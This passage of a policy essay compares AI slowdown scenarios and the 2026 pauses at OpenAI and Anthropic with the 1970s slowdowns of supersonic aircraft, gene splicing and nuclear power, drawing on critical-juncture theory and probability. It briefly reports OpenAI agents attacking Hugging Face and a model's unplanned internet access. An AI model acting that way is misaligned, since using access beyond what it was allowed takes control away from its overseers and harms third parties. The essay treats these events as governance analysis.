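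Pachocki published OpenAI's loss over time to show what such a limit would measure, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. Companies rarely share such data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks loss needs to be combined with others. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could respect the limit and still use that stage to make its models much more capable.

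Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think the measure is too easy to game. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They think loss limits would be useful, but less useful than other proposals.

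Computing power is an awkward alternative. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap of $10^{27}$ would have allowed all of these. MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$, a hundred times lower than Kaplan's figure, might have stopped many.

These slowdowns do not mean that the companies have stopped racing. Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's loss curve over the past year or so. OpenAI's two pauses would not show up in that curve, because they affected reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about three months after saying that it would slow Astra's development and within a month of ending its second pause. Amodei still argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) writes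 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety as well, and that this encourages its competitors to race too.

### Did the break-in cause the slowdowns?

The table lists what the two companies slowed and the reasons they gave.

| When | Who | What slowed | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Until OpenAI had approved each one | The break-in |
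| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | The break-in, Astra's test results and fast internal progress |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | The need for more evidence of alignment |
| September–October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Until 23 October | A model's unplanned internet access |
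| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters improve | The risk of misuse |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit |

The break-in clearly led to the measure in the first row, because OpenAI immediately restricted exactly the kind of activity that had gone wrong. The cause of the wider measures in August is harder to isolate, since the Astra results would have required OpenAI to slow that model's development even without the attack on Hugging Face.

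Anthropic's delay is the hardest case. In September Amodei said that the break-in and drastically faster AI progress since about the summer had convinced him the industry must slow down. But in November he wrote that the delay was not due to "any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern about one. The two statements are compatible if he meant that nothing had gone wrong just before the decision, and that the break-in had earlier changed his general view of how careful a company should be. Still, listing the delay as a direct effect of a warning event would contradict Amodei, who announced it.

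There is also no unaffected company to compare with OpenAI, because every frontier developer heard about the attack. The earlier appeals suggest that some pressure to slow down would have built up without it. Companies also choose which delays to announce, so the table would omit any company that quietly postponed a training run, or quietly brought one forward while its rivals were waiting.

Nobody in 2026 chose between racing and slowing down for AI development as a whole. Two companies made several narrower decisions, most of which included a condition for resuming. Someone who thinks a single large decision is necessary could argue that so little slowed down because nobody made one. Anthropic's next choice is due in January, when it can begin the postponed training run or wait longer, since it promised a delay of "at least" six weeks.

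## Three earlier slowdowns: supersonic aircraft, gene splicing and nuclear power

The AI slowdowns of 2026 are too recent for their results to be known, but three American slowdowns from the 1970s have a longer record. Congress stopped paying for a supersonic airliner, biologists interrupted some of their own experiments with DNA, and electricity companies stopped ordering nuclear reactors. The cases differ in who slowed the technology and why, so they are useful for seeing how a slowdown can come about, but not for estimating how often attempts succeed, since they include no failed attempts.

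| Question | Supersonic airliner | Gene splicing | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Congress, by narrow majorities | Biologists, then the agency that funded most of them | Electricity companies, each for its own plants |
| What prompted the decision? | A budget deadline, after years of complaints about noise and cost | A new technique that had not yet harmed anyone | Poor economics, and later an accident as well |
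| What was already in place? | A project that could not continue without public money | A small profession that depended on public grants | A federal regulator, organised opponents and a shrinking order book |
| Did anyone reverse it? | No, though supporters tried within two months | Yes, in steps | Companies finished many reactors but ordered no more for at least 25 years |

### Congress and the supersonic airliner

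Boeing's supersonic transport, or SST, was meant to carry 300 passengers and compete with the British-French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144. Airlines ordered 122 of them, according to HistoryLink. But the first design had wings that swung back in flight, and it proved too heavy and complex.

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people below hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) flew supersonic planes over Oklahoma City for six months, producing eight booms a day, to find out how much annoyance and damage they caused. The results should have favored the supersonic transport (SST), since, as Time pointed out, about a third of the city's people depended on the aviation industry. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers the booms the key to the SST's defeat. He writes that until 1966 the opposition revolved largely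 around one man, Bo Lundberg. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, then ran a citizens' league against the boom, and in 1970 a Coalition Against the SST brought the campaign to Congress.

By then the SST also looked very expensive. On 18 March 1971 Representative Sidney Yates moved to strike out its funding, and he began with the cost (Congressional Record, 1971). The prototypes would cost about $1.5 billion, and Boeing would need another $3–4 billion to produce the first commercial plane. Yates thought nobody in the struggling aerospace industry could raise that much, so Boeing would come back to Congress and argue that the country had spent too much to stop. Concorde had started with a limit of $400 million and had already passed $2 billion. He also objected that taxpayers would be paying for a plane that belonged to a private company.

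The vote came that month because of an earlier compromise. In December 1970 the Senate had rejected the SST 52–41, according to the University of Northern Iowa, while the House still supported it. The two chambers agreed to keep funding the SST until the end of March and then vote separately on it. The House then reversed itself and backed Yates 217–204, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 14*. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported 218–204, followed by a second vote of 215–204. Six days later a motion to restore the money failed in the Senate 46–51, Voteview records.

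The votes on the supersonic plane would make an excellent branch point for a scenario, because seven representatives or three senators could have reversed the result in their chamber by changing sides. Time's *The Congress* reports that before the Senate vote, supporters counted 49 senators against the plane, 47 for it and two undecided Republicans. If President Nixon had won over both, his vice president could have broken the tie. Nixon telephoned one and wrote to the other, Margaret Chase Smith, who voted no.

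But winning the Senate wouldn't have saved the SST, because the House had already refused the money. The most likely result would have been another compromise and another deadline. The opposition also wasn't limited to two hesitant senators. Time noted that the 11 senators who had arrived since the December vote opposed the SST by the same margin as the 11 they replaced. When the Nixon administration tried to revive the project in May, the Senate struck out the $85.3 million by 58–37, a much wider margin than in March. It then voted 92–3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). Many of the plane's supporters had evidently accepted that it was finished.

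Congress could stop the SST more easily than governments can stop AI, because the project's funding was due to run out and both chambers had to agree to continue it. AI companies raise most of their money privately, and their training runs go ahead unless somebody intervenes. A vote as close as those of March 1971 would leave the companies free to carry on.

The United States also dropped out of the race to build a supersonic airliner (SST) while its rivals were still in it. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003 but never made the American decision look foolish. According to Energy Daily, Concorde ended mainly because of economic and environmental problems. Two years after cancelling the SST, the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise, whoever built the plane. NASA later returned to the idea of a supersonic airliner, but that programme ended too,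 and *Quieting the Boom* (Benson, 2013) describes its end under the heading "Surrendering Again to the Sonic Boom". America lost some prestige and some jobs by letting a rival build the first supersonic airliner. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate the world will find it much harder to drop out.

### The biologists who stopped and started again

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, involves joining DNA from different sources and putting it into a cell that copies it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, called to warn him that the hybrid could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed the riskiest part of the work. This account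 comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the controversy that followed.

The technique soon became much easier. In June 1973 a conference heard that an enzyme could cut and join DNA of different origins, and that two researchers had used it to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. The next morning the participants who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its answer in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

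- giving bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg's committee deferred its own experiments and asked others to do the same. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked instead for tools that would make a slowdown possible later. Their position was harder because most of them could not have stopped their companies' research by stopping their own work.

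About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Their main decision was to resume work, although people often remember the meeting for the scientists' self-restraint. On the last morning, the biologist Sydney Brenner asked for a vote on whether "the pause is over" and work should proceed with safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. The participants then argued about the details until lunch, when all but four or five of them approved a provisional statement. A lawyer's talk the evening before, on how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, may have helped. Fredrickson thinks such warnings made the participants more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun.

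The rules that followed the seven-month moratorium lasted much longer. An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of protection. Talbot describes four levels for laboratories in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The lowest resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, while at the highest, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

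NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the great majority of the research and could withdraw its grants. Most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month stop to research requiring tighter containment at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work continue under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed.

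Within six months of issuing the guidelines, NIH had good reason to revise them. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regrets that they were written without consulting enough experts on infection, who could have explained how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, was to cause an epidemic. Experts at a workshop in June 1977 reached that conclusion and agreed that adding recombinant DNA would not make K-12 dangerous. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines. It had to get the revision past public hearings, an environmental assessment and a government department that took a strong interest, while opponents sued to stop the research. The new version took effect in January 1979. Fredrickson says the rules had been "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

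After that, NIH revised the rules about every three months, because the new version let anyone propose an amendment for the committee to consider in public. In July 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of all studies, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). David Baltimore, who had served on Berg's committee in 1974, now co-wrote a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. The NIH committee voted 17–3 for an alternative that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines were still in force in 2018, when NIH proposed to simplify them again.

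This history should reassure anyone who worries that a temporary restriction will become permanent, but it also shows how an oversight in drafting can prolong one. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode set the research back by two or three years at most. He blames the delay in relaxing the rules more on the lack of a procedure for amending them than on their initial strictness. MIRI's draft treaty has an amendment procedure, but it requires America and China to agree, which could make the treaty as hard to change as one with no procedure.

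Some of the experiments the biologists had banned could have shown whether the ban was necessary, and a halt to AI would raise the same problem. The biologists solved it partly because the rules allowed most research to continue behind barriers, so laboratories kept gaining experience, and because NIH paid for experiments to measure the risks. They could also draw on existing knowledge about infections. Under a halt, AI researchers could still study existing models, but they have no equivalent of a century of work on infectious disease to help them predict how a stronger model would behave.

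### Reactor orders before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. Figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* make it very hard to believe that the decline of American nuclear power began there. Koomey quotes newspapers and magazines on this "received wisdom" in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?*

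| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Reactor orders fell by 90% between 1973 and 1975. From 1975 to 1978 companies ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37, so the industry was already shrinking its plans when the accident happened. Of the 124 cancellations recorded up to 2003, 53 (43%) had been made by the end of 1978. Hultman and Koomey (2013) give a similar figure, 40%, for 1960 to 2010. They accept that fears about safety turned the public against new reactors, but argue that nuclear power already faced serious economic problems and was struggling to compete.

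Most of the decline before 1979 therefore looks more like a stall than a slowdown. Activists wanted less nuclear power, but a company that expected to lose money on a reactor could cancel it without sharing their fears. No one settled the matter at a meeting, and each company needed to consider only its own plants.

The accident may still have done a lot of damage to the orders that remained. At the end of 1978, 125 reactors were on order but did not yet have a licence to run at full power. Companies eventually finished 51 of them and cancelled 71, and the other three were neither finished nor cancelled. In the four years before 1979, companies cancelled the equivalent of 22% of the unfinished orders they had at the start. In the next four years, they cancelled 38%. Three Mile Island probably caused some of the increase, but America also went through two recessions in those years, and the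 annual figures aren't enough to separate the causes.

The government responded to the accident with stricter inspections and safety rules, and the industry set up organisations to coordinate its own reforms, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*. The plant's undamaged reactor did not restart until 1985, *Physics Today* reports. Regulators issued 13 construction permits in 1978, two in 1979 and none in the following 24 years.

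In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take something close to the traditional view, arguing that the Three Mile Island accident turned the public against nuclear energy, halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and held back innovation. Taken literally, the claim about the fleet is wrong. The number of working reactors rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 12.5% to 19%, because companies were still finishing reactors they had ordered years earlier.

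A better version of the argument is that the accident made a slump permanent. Orders had collapsed before, from 29 in 1967 to nine in 1969, and then recovered to a new record within four years. They might have recovered again in the 1980s if the public had trusted reactors and the rules had stayed the same. The order figures don't rule this out. But the accident would then have mattered because it prevented a recovery, not because it stopped a healthy industry. An equally bad accident in 1973, when companies were ordering 42 reactors a year, might have led to better safety rules and a brief dip in orders.

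AI forecasters could make the same mistake about a future warning event. If an AI system caused a disaster after investors had already begun to withdraw, later writers might say the disaster caused a slowdown that had mostly financial causes. Governments that believed them would overestimate how much the next disaster would slow AI development.

### How quickly people could act

None of these technologies could speed up its own development, so people could argue for years without that development getting much faster in the meantime. Opponents of the SST took most of a decade to win, and biologists took three years to get from their vote in June 1973 to federal guidelines.

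There may not be that much time if AI speeds up its own research. The events of *AI 2027* up to the committee's vote take less than three years. The biologists' rules also described laboratories and bacteria, which changed slowly. An AI rule that took three years to write might describe systems nobody used any more.

A single laboratory can act faster than a whole field. Berg postponed his experiment within months of Pollack's call, and OpenAI restricted its research immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But it took three more years and a much easier gene-splicing technique before anyone asked other biologists to stop too.

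## What a single fork shows and what it hides

The table compares the scenarios, proposals and real slowdowns. "Later decisions" are those that each story or historical record describes after the first decision.

| Case | Who decides | What prompts the decision | What must already be in place | Later decisions | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A committee of ten | A leaked memo | Evidence against the AI, and a lead over China | At least six | The slowdown, yes; the race, no |
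| *AI 2040*, Plan A | A president, with China | An election | Monitoring equipment | At least four, plus each rise in the ceiling | Yes, until 2040 |
| CFG: Diplomacy | Two leaders, then many governments | A breach, then a company's appeal | A hotline and contacts between researchers | Several, then a yearly review | Yes |
| CFG: Arms race truce | Two governments | A blockade | Very little | Not described | Easily |
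| CFG: Plateau and Big AI | Nobody sets out to slow AI | A failed training run, or market power | Nothing | None | Progress may resume unprompted |
| CFG: Take-off | People advised by AI | A wish to think first | Trust in AI systems | Not described | Unclear |
| UK government's futures | Nobody | Technical limits or a conflict | Not stated | None | Not stated |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Almost everyone | Cheaper, better services | AI that can replace people | Very many | With growing difficulty |
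| *AI as Normal Technology* | Each industry's regulator | Visible failures | Slow adoption | Some in every industry | Yes |
| Barnett and Scher's off switch | Governments | Recognition of the danger | Chip monitoring and legal powers | At least one, to use it | Yes |
| MIRI's draft treaty | America and China first | Fear of an unseen threshold | A map of the world's chips | Amendments | Only if both agree |
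| Aguirre's gates | Legislatures, then America and China | Campaigning or an accident | Records of computing power | Several | Yes |
| Winter and Bullock's preparations | Governments | Evidence that rules are needed | Expert staff and audits | The main one is still to come | Yes |
| IFP's pacing | The US government and companies | A risk threshold | Guidelines and verification | One at each threshold | Yes |
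| OpenAI, 2026 | The company | A break-in, then test results | Internal safety rules | At least four | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The company | No incident, by its own account | Very little | One in January, one with each frontier model | Yes |
| Supersonic airliner | Congress | A budget deadline | Dependence on public money | One failed revival | In principle |
| Gene splicing | Biologists, then their funder | A new technique | Grants the funder could withdraw | Dozens of revisions | Yes, in steps |
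| Nuclear power | Electricity companies | Poor economics, then an accident | Orders that companies could still cancel | 124 cancellations by 2003 | Nobody did for 25 years |

Forecasters put the choice late and leave it to a few people, whereas advocates put it early and give it to governments. Scenarios meant to prepare officials for several futures depend more on incidents, markets and technical luck, or describe no decision at all. It is hard to tell whether the kind of author or the purpose matters more, because most groups wrote for only one purpose. The AI Futures Project, however, wrote both a forecast and a recommendation. The outcome of the forecast depends on a committee that readers can't join, while the outcome of the recommendation depends on an election in which American readers can vote. Much the same team wrote both, so the difference in who decides probably comes from the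 difference in purpose. But both stories centre on one big choice, which may reflect the team's expectation of a very fast intelligence explosion.

Of the five real slowdowns, only OpenAI's began with an accident. Scenarios use dramatic incidents more often, perhaps because one frightening scene can explain why people change their minds. Five cases are too few to show that accidents rarely start slowdowns, and they aren't a random sample.

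The older slowdowns also contain more decisions than most of the stories. This is partly because a historian can count 124 cancelled reactors in a government table, while a novelist would struggle to hold readers' attention through that many cancellation scenes.

### When choices have lasting effects

Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for something much like a fork. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. Economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, so powerful people have more options, and their choices are hard to undo afterwards. How short the period must be depends on how much later the outcome comes, so a decade could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the next year.

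The same period can be critical for one institution and unimportant for another. July 2026 may have been a critical juncture for the security of OpenAI's research, while federal law on AI hardly changed. A fork labelled "race or slowdown" doesn't show which institution the choice is supposed to change.

Capoccia and Kelemen don't count a tipping point as a critical juncture. A tipping point comes when a cause that has built up over many years passes a threshold and the outcome changes quickly. Acting just before the threshold might prevent the change, but so might acting five years earlier, so no short period stands out as the time to choose. Gradual disempowerment would end in such a tipping point. The committee meeting in *AI 2027* is a better candidate for a critical juncture, because the leak gives the committee options that nobody had a month earlier.

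A critical juncture can also end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen include near misses, in which people seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it. They warn that studying only the changes that happened leads to weaker conclusions about what causes change. The list of real slowdowns above has this problem because it leaves out every company that almost paused.

*Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck 2017) uses a stricter definition, under which a critical juncture has to create new institutions that last ("no legacy, no critical juncture"). The vote to continue in *AI 2027* would count as a near miss for Capoccia and Kelemen but probably not count at all for Collier and Munck. The stricter definition suits historians, who know what lasted, but is much less useful to people living through events who want to know whether now is the time to act.

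Historians also have to find evidence of how close people came to choosing differently. In *Critical Junctures*, a later survey of the field, Capoccia asks them to establish who the main decision-makers were and which options were really available, not just imaginable. A scenario's author can simply write in a 6–4 vote. The close vote shows that the author wanted the outcome to look open, but readers need another reason to believe it would be.

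### A leak followed by a vote

*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* argues that when researchers call an event a critical juncture for some outcome, it is hard to know exactly what they mean. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates two kinds of cause that the term conflates. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do. Productive conditions then determine which of the newly possible outcomes occurs.

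In *AI 2027*, the leak is a permissive condition. It forces OpenBrain's leaders to share a decision they could otherwise have put off, but it cannot explain why the two endings differ, because it happens in both. The productive conditions are whatever sways the deciding members, such as how they read the evidence, what they stand to lose and which options somebody has prepared for them.

A slowdown requires both a leak and a majority of the ten committee members. Without the leak, the committee doesn't vote, so OpenBrain carries on even if most members would have voted to slow down. If there is a leak but no majority for slowing down, OpenBrain still carries on, but with the whole country watching. A person who credits the whistleblower and a person who credits the committee can therefore both be right.

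The distinction helps in deciding what to work on. Legal protection for whistleblowers and duties to disclose incidents create more occasions on which people can choose, while briefing the likely decision-makers or having a workable plan ready affects what they choose. Someone who thinks officials would slow AI down if they knew the facts has more reason to work on disclosure, and someone who thinks officials would race even then has more reason to work on the plan.

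Verification is harder to classify because its role depends on which cases one compares. It removes a constraint, the fear that a rival will cheat, so it looks permissive. But if one government has verification technology and another doesn't, and only the first agrees to slow down, verification helped to produce the difference.

A forked scenario keeps everything before the fork the same in both endings, so the vote at the fork appears to cause the whole difference between them. The security failures, the length of the lead and the quality of the evidence can only be conditions that allowed either ending. This result comes from the design of the comparison. Two stories with the same vote but different security in February would have made security look decisive.

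### Change without a decisive moment

Institutions can also change a great deal without anything that looks like a fork. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) begins with the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish because it excluded the party's own voters. Labour governments had several chances but never did. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one later removed most of the hereditary members. By 2006 this aristocratic chamber had become a notable defender of civil liberties.

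Mahoney and Thelen's "A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change" distinguishes four kinds of gradual change. Which kind to expect depends on whether opponents can easily block new rules, and on how much freedom officials have in applying the existing ones. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from their work.

| Kind of change | What happens | Most likely when | Example from AI |
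|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Opponents are weak and the rules leave little freedom | A treaty replaces companies' own safety policies |
| Layering | People add new rules beside the old ones | Opponents are strong and the rules leave little freedom | Outside evaluators start work inside a company that is still racing |
| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes with the world around them | Opponents are strong and the rules leave much freedom | A cap on computing power restrains less as algorithms improve |
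| Conversion | People use the old rules for a new purpose | Opponents are weak and the rules leave much freedom | A state sues an AI company under existing law |

"Drift" here has Mahoney and Thelen's meaning, which covers only cases where nobody updates a rule that has stopped working as it used to. A society that hands one decision after another to AI is drifting in the ordinary sense, but that by itself doesn't meet their definition.

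On this theory, a country is unlikely to decide to slow down all at once. In Washington, the president and either chamber of Congress can block a new law, and China can block a treaty. With so many vetoes, policy is more likely to change through small additions to the present system and old rules slowly losing their force. Far fewer people can veto a chief executive's order to stop a training run, so a single decisive choice is more believable in a company than in a government, although its effects would be much more limited.

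Small additions can grow. When Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, the law nearly failed, and Congress deliberately passed a weak version. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, courts read the law broadly, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world. The voluntary guidelines that IFP proposes might grow stronger in a similar way, or they might equally weaken, since officials with the freedom to interpret a rule generously can also neglect it.

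The main objection to relying on this process for AI is that it is too slow. Reforming the House of Lords took most of a century, far longer than a fast intelligence explosion would allow.

### When disasters change policy

Many people expect a disaster to bring about changes that gradual reform can't. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. In his account, policy changes when three things come together: a problem that people notice, a solution that somebody has already worked out, and a favourable political mood. A disaster makes people notice the problem and perhaps creates the favourable mood, but it doesn't supply the solution.

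In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some of them changed policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, describes the events he looks for. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal a future danger, they affect a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. He calls these *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

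Many disasters cause a burst of news coverage and little else. A single event seldom creates an opportunity for new policy. That opportunity more often comes after a government has experienced the same problem several times, and it lasts only about as long as the public and the press pay attention. Even strong attention may achieve nothing when the issue is bitterly divisive. School shootings in the United States, for example, regularly dominate the agenda but do not often change the law.

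Some disasters do change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security worldwide. The oil spill is the more encouraging precedent for people drafting AI treaties that nobody will sign yet, because Congress had been arguing about oil spills for years and could build on that debate.

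OpenAI's break-in fits much of Birkland's definition. It was sudden, it hit identifiable companies, and it revealed a danger larger than the harm it did. An accident that a company kept secret would not fit, however serious, because the public would hear of it too late or not at all. Warning events therefore have their own preconditions, including someone willing or obliged to disclose them.

A disaster may also lead to a lot of policy of the wrong kind. DeLeo and colleagues found that Covid-19 only partly fitted Birkland's definition, since it was neither sudden nor local. Congress still passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. Almost all of this legislation dealt with the pandemic's effects, through relief payments, testing and looser rules for existing programmes, and none of it aimed to prevent another pandemic. After an AI disaster,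 a government could similarly compensate the victims and pay for better cybersecurity without changing the pace of AI development.

Collier and Munck warn against treating a shock and a critical juncture as the same thing. In one of the studies they discuss, the critical juncture is the change in American law after 11 September, and the attacks only triggered it. The Great Depression was a far larger shock than most, but it did not directly contribute to the changes in labour politics that Collier had studied in eight Latin American countries. A scenario in which an accident leads straight to a slowdown leaves out the period when people decide what the accident means.

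### One choice, four steps or eight chances

The number of decisions in a story greatly affects the odds, even if no single decision looks unlikely. The percentages below are invented.

| Shape of the story | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One choice | The vote could go either way | 50% chance of a slowdown |
| Four required steps | Each has a 70% chance | $0.7^4$, or 24% |
| Eight chances over two years | A slowdown has a 10% chance of starting each quarter | $1-0.9^8$, or 57% |
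| Slowdowns that start and lapse | A 10% chance of starting and a 30% chance of lapsing each quarter | The world is slowed 25% of the time |

To get the last figure, let $s$ be the share of time during which AI development is slowed. In the long run slowdowns must begin as often as they end, so

$$0.1(1-s)=0.3s,$$

which gives $s=0.25$. Each slowdown lasts a little over three quarters on average.

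The third and fourth rows use the same 10% chance of starting a slowdown. There is a 57% chance that one begins within the two years, but only about a 25% chance that one is in force at the end. If AI becomes dangerous at the end of the period, the second figure matters more for safety. Doubling the chance of starting, from 10% to 20%, would raise the long-run share of time spent in a slowdown from 25% to 40%, and so would halving the chance of lapsing, from 30% to 15%. Stories that end with the decision to slow down leave out whether the slowdown lasts, which is where half of the improvement could come from.

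Each result depends on an assumption about how the events are related:

- **Four steps.** The 24% assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the others. If all four really depended on one thing, such as the president's support, they would succeed or fail together and the chance would be 70%. If they competed for the same money and goodwill, it could be well below 24%.
- **Eight chances.** The 57% assumes a fresh chance every quarter. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that politics makes a slowdown impossible, and that otherwise it has a 20% chance each quarter. The first quarter still offers 10%, but the total over two years falls to 42%. After eight quarters without a slowdown, the chance in the ninth would be only about 3%, because the long wait suggests that slowing down was impossible all along.
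- **Chances that improve.** Failed attempts may leave behind auditors, draft laws and people who know one another. If the chance started at 10% and rose by two percentage points each quarter, the total would be 78%.
- **Starting and lapsing.** The 25% assumes that danger and slowdowns are unrelated. If people tend to slow down when AI looks most dangerous, the slowed quarter of the time is worth more than it seems. If slowdowns tend to collapse just then, because the prize for breaking them is greatest, it is worth less.

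Even the first row has a hidden assumption, which is that somebody will hold the vote.

### Why a detailed story seems likely

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge the combination more likely anyway, because it can fit their idea of how the world works better than one of the events does alone.

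In one experiment, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though relations could have broken down for many other reasons. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online post about the research, points out that each group saw only one of the statements, which rules out the explanation that people took the plain statement to mean a suspension without an invasion. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

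A forked scenario gives reasons for its events throughout. Each detail makes the next more believable but the whole sequence less probable. Both endings become more believable this way, so the effect may not favour slowing down over racing. Futures that nobody has written up, such as a decade of partial slowdowns by different companies for different reasons, seem less believable by comparison. They don't make a good story, but as a group they may be more probable than either ending.

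People make this mistake less often when they think in frequencies. A reader could imagine 100 companies that each discover worrying evidence about their best model, instead of asking whether a committee would vote to slow down. The reader could then estimate in how many companies the evidence leaks, in how many of those the government steps in, and in how many of those anyone puts a slowdown to a vote. Most readers will find that the number shrinks faster than they expected.

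Detail is still useful for finding a plan's weak points, but readers may mistake a story's usefulness for evidence that its events are likely.

### The case for one fork

A single fork is the best way to show the effect of a single choice, because both endings begin from the same situation. This allows the comparison Capoccia and Kelemen ask historians to make between what happened and what could have happened. A single fork also keeps the scenario short. A scenario with four yes-or-no branch points would need $2^4=16$ endings, and few people would read them all.

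Forks also remind readers that somebody has to act. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that politicians decided which side of the road much of Europe drives on, in answer to economists who sometimes explain lasting conventions by small accidents, such as a few early drivers happening to keep right and everyone else copying them. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's armies spread it across a large part of the continent. In the same way, a handful of executives and officials could have far more influence over AI than everyone else's small decisions combined.

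The preconditions for a change may exist for decades without producing it. Capoccia describes a study of Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which changed how the country elected its parliament. Both the public and members of the elite had wanted reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, with demand rising in hard times and falling in good ones. According to the study, reform came because of particular decisions between 1827 and 1835, including personal choices by the Duke of Wellington and Robert Peel. Other historians credit a long build-up of pressure instead. But if the study is right, a country could have auditors, inspectors and a draft treaty ready for fifty years without anyone using them.

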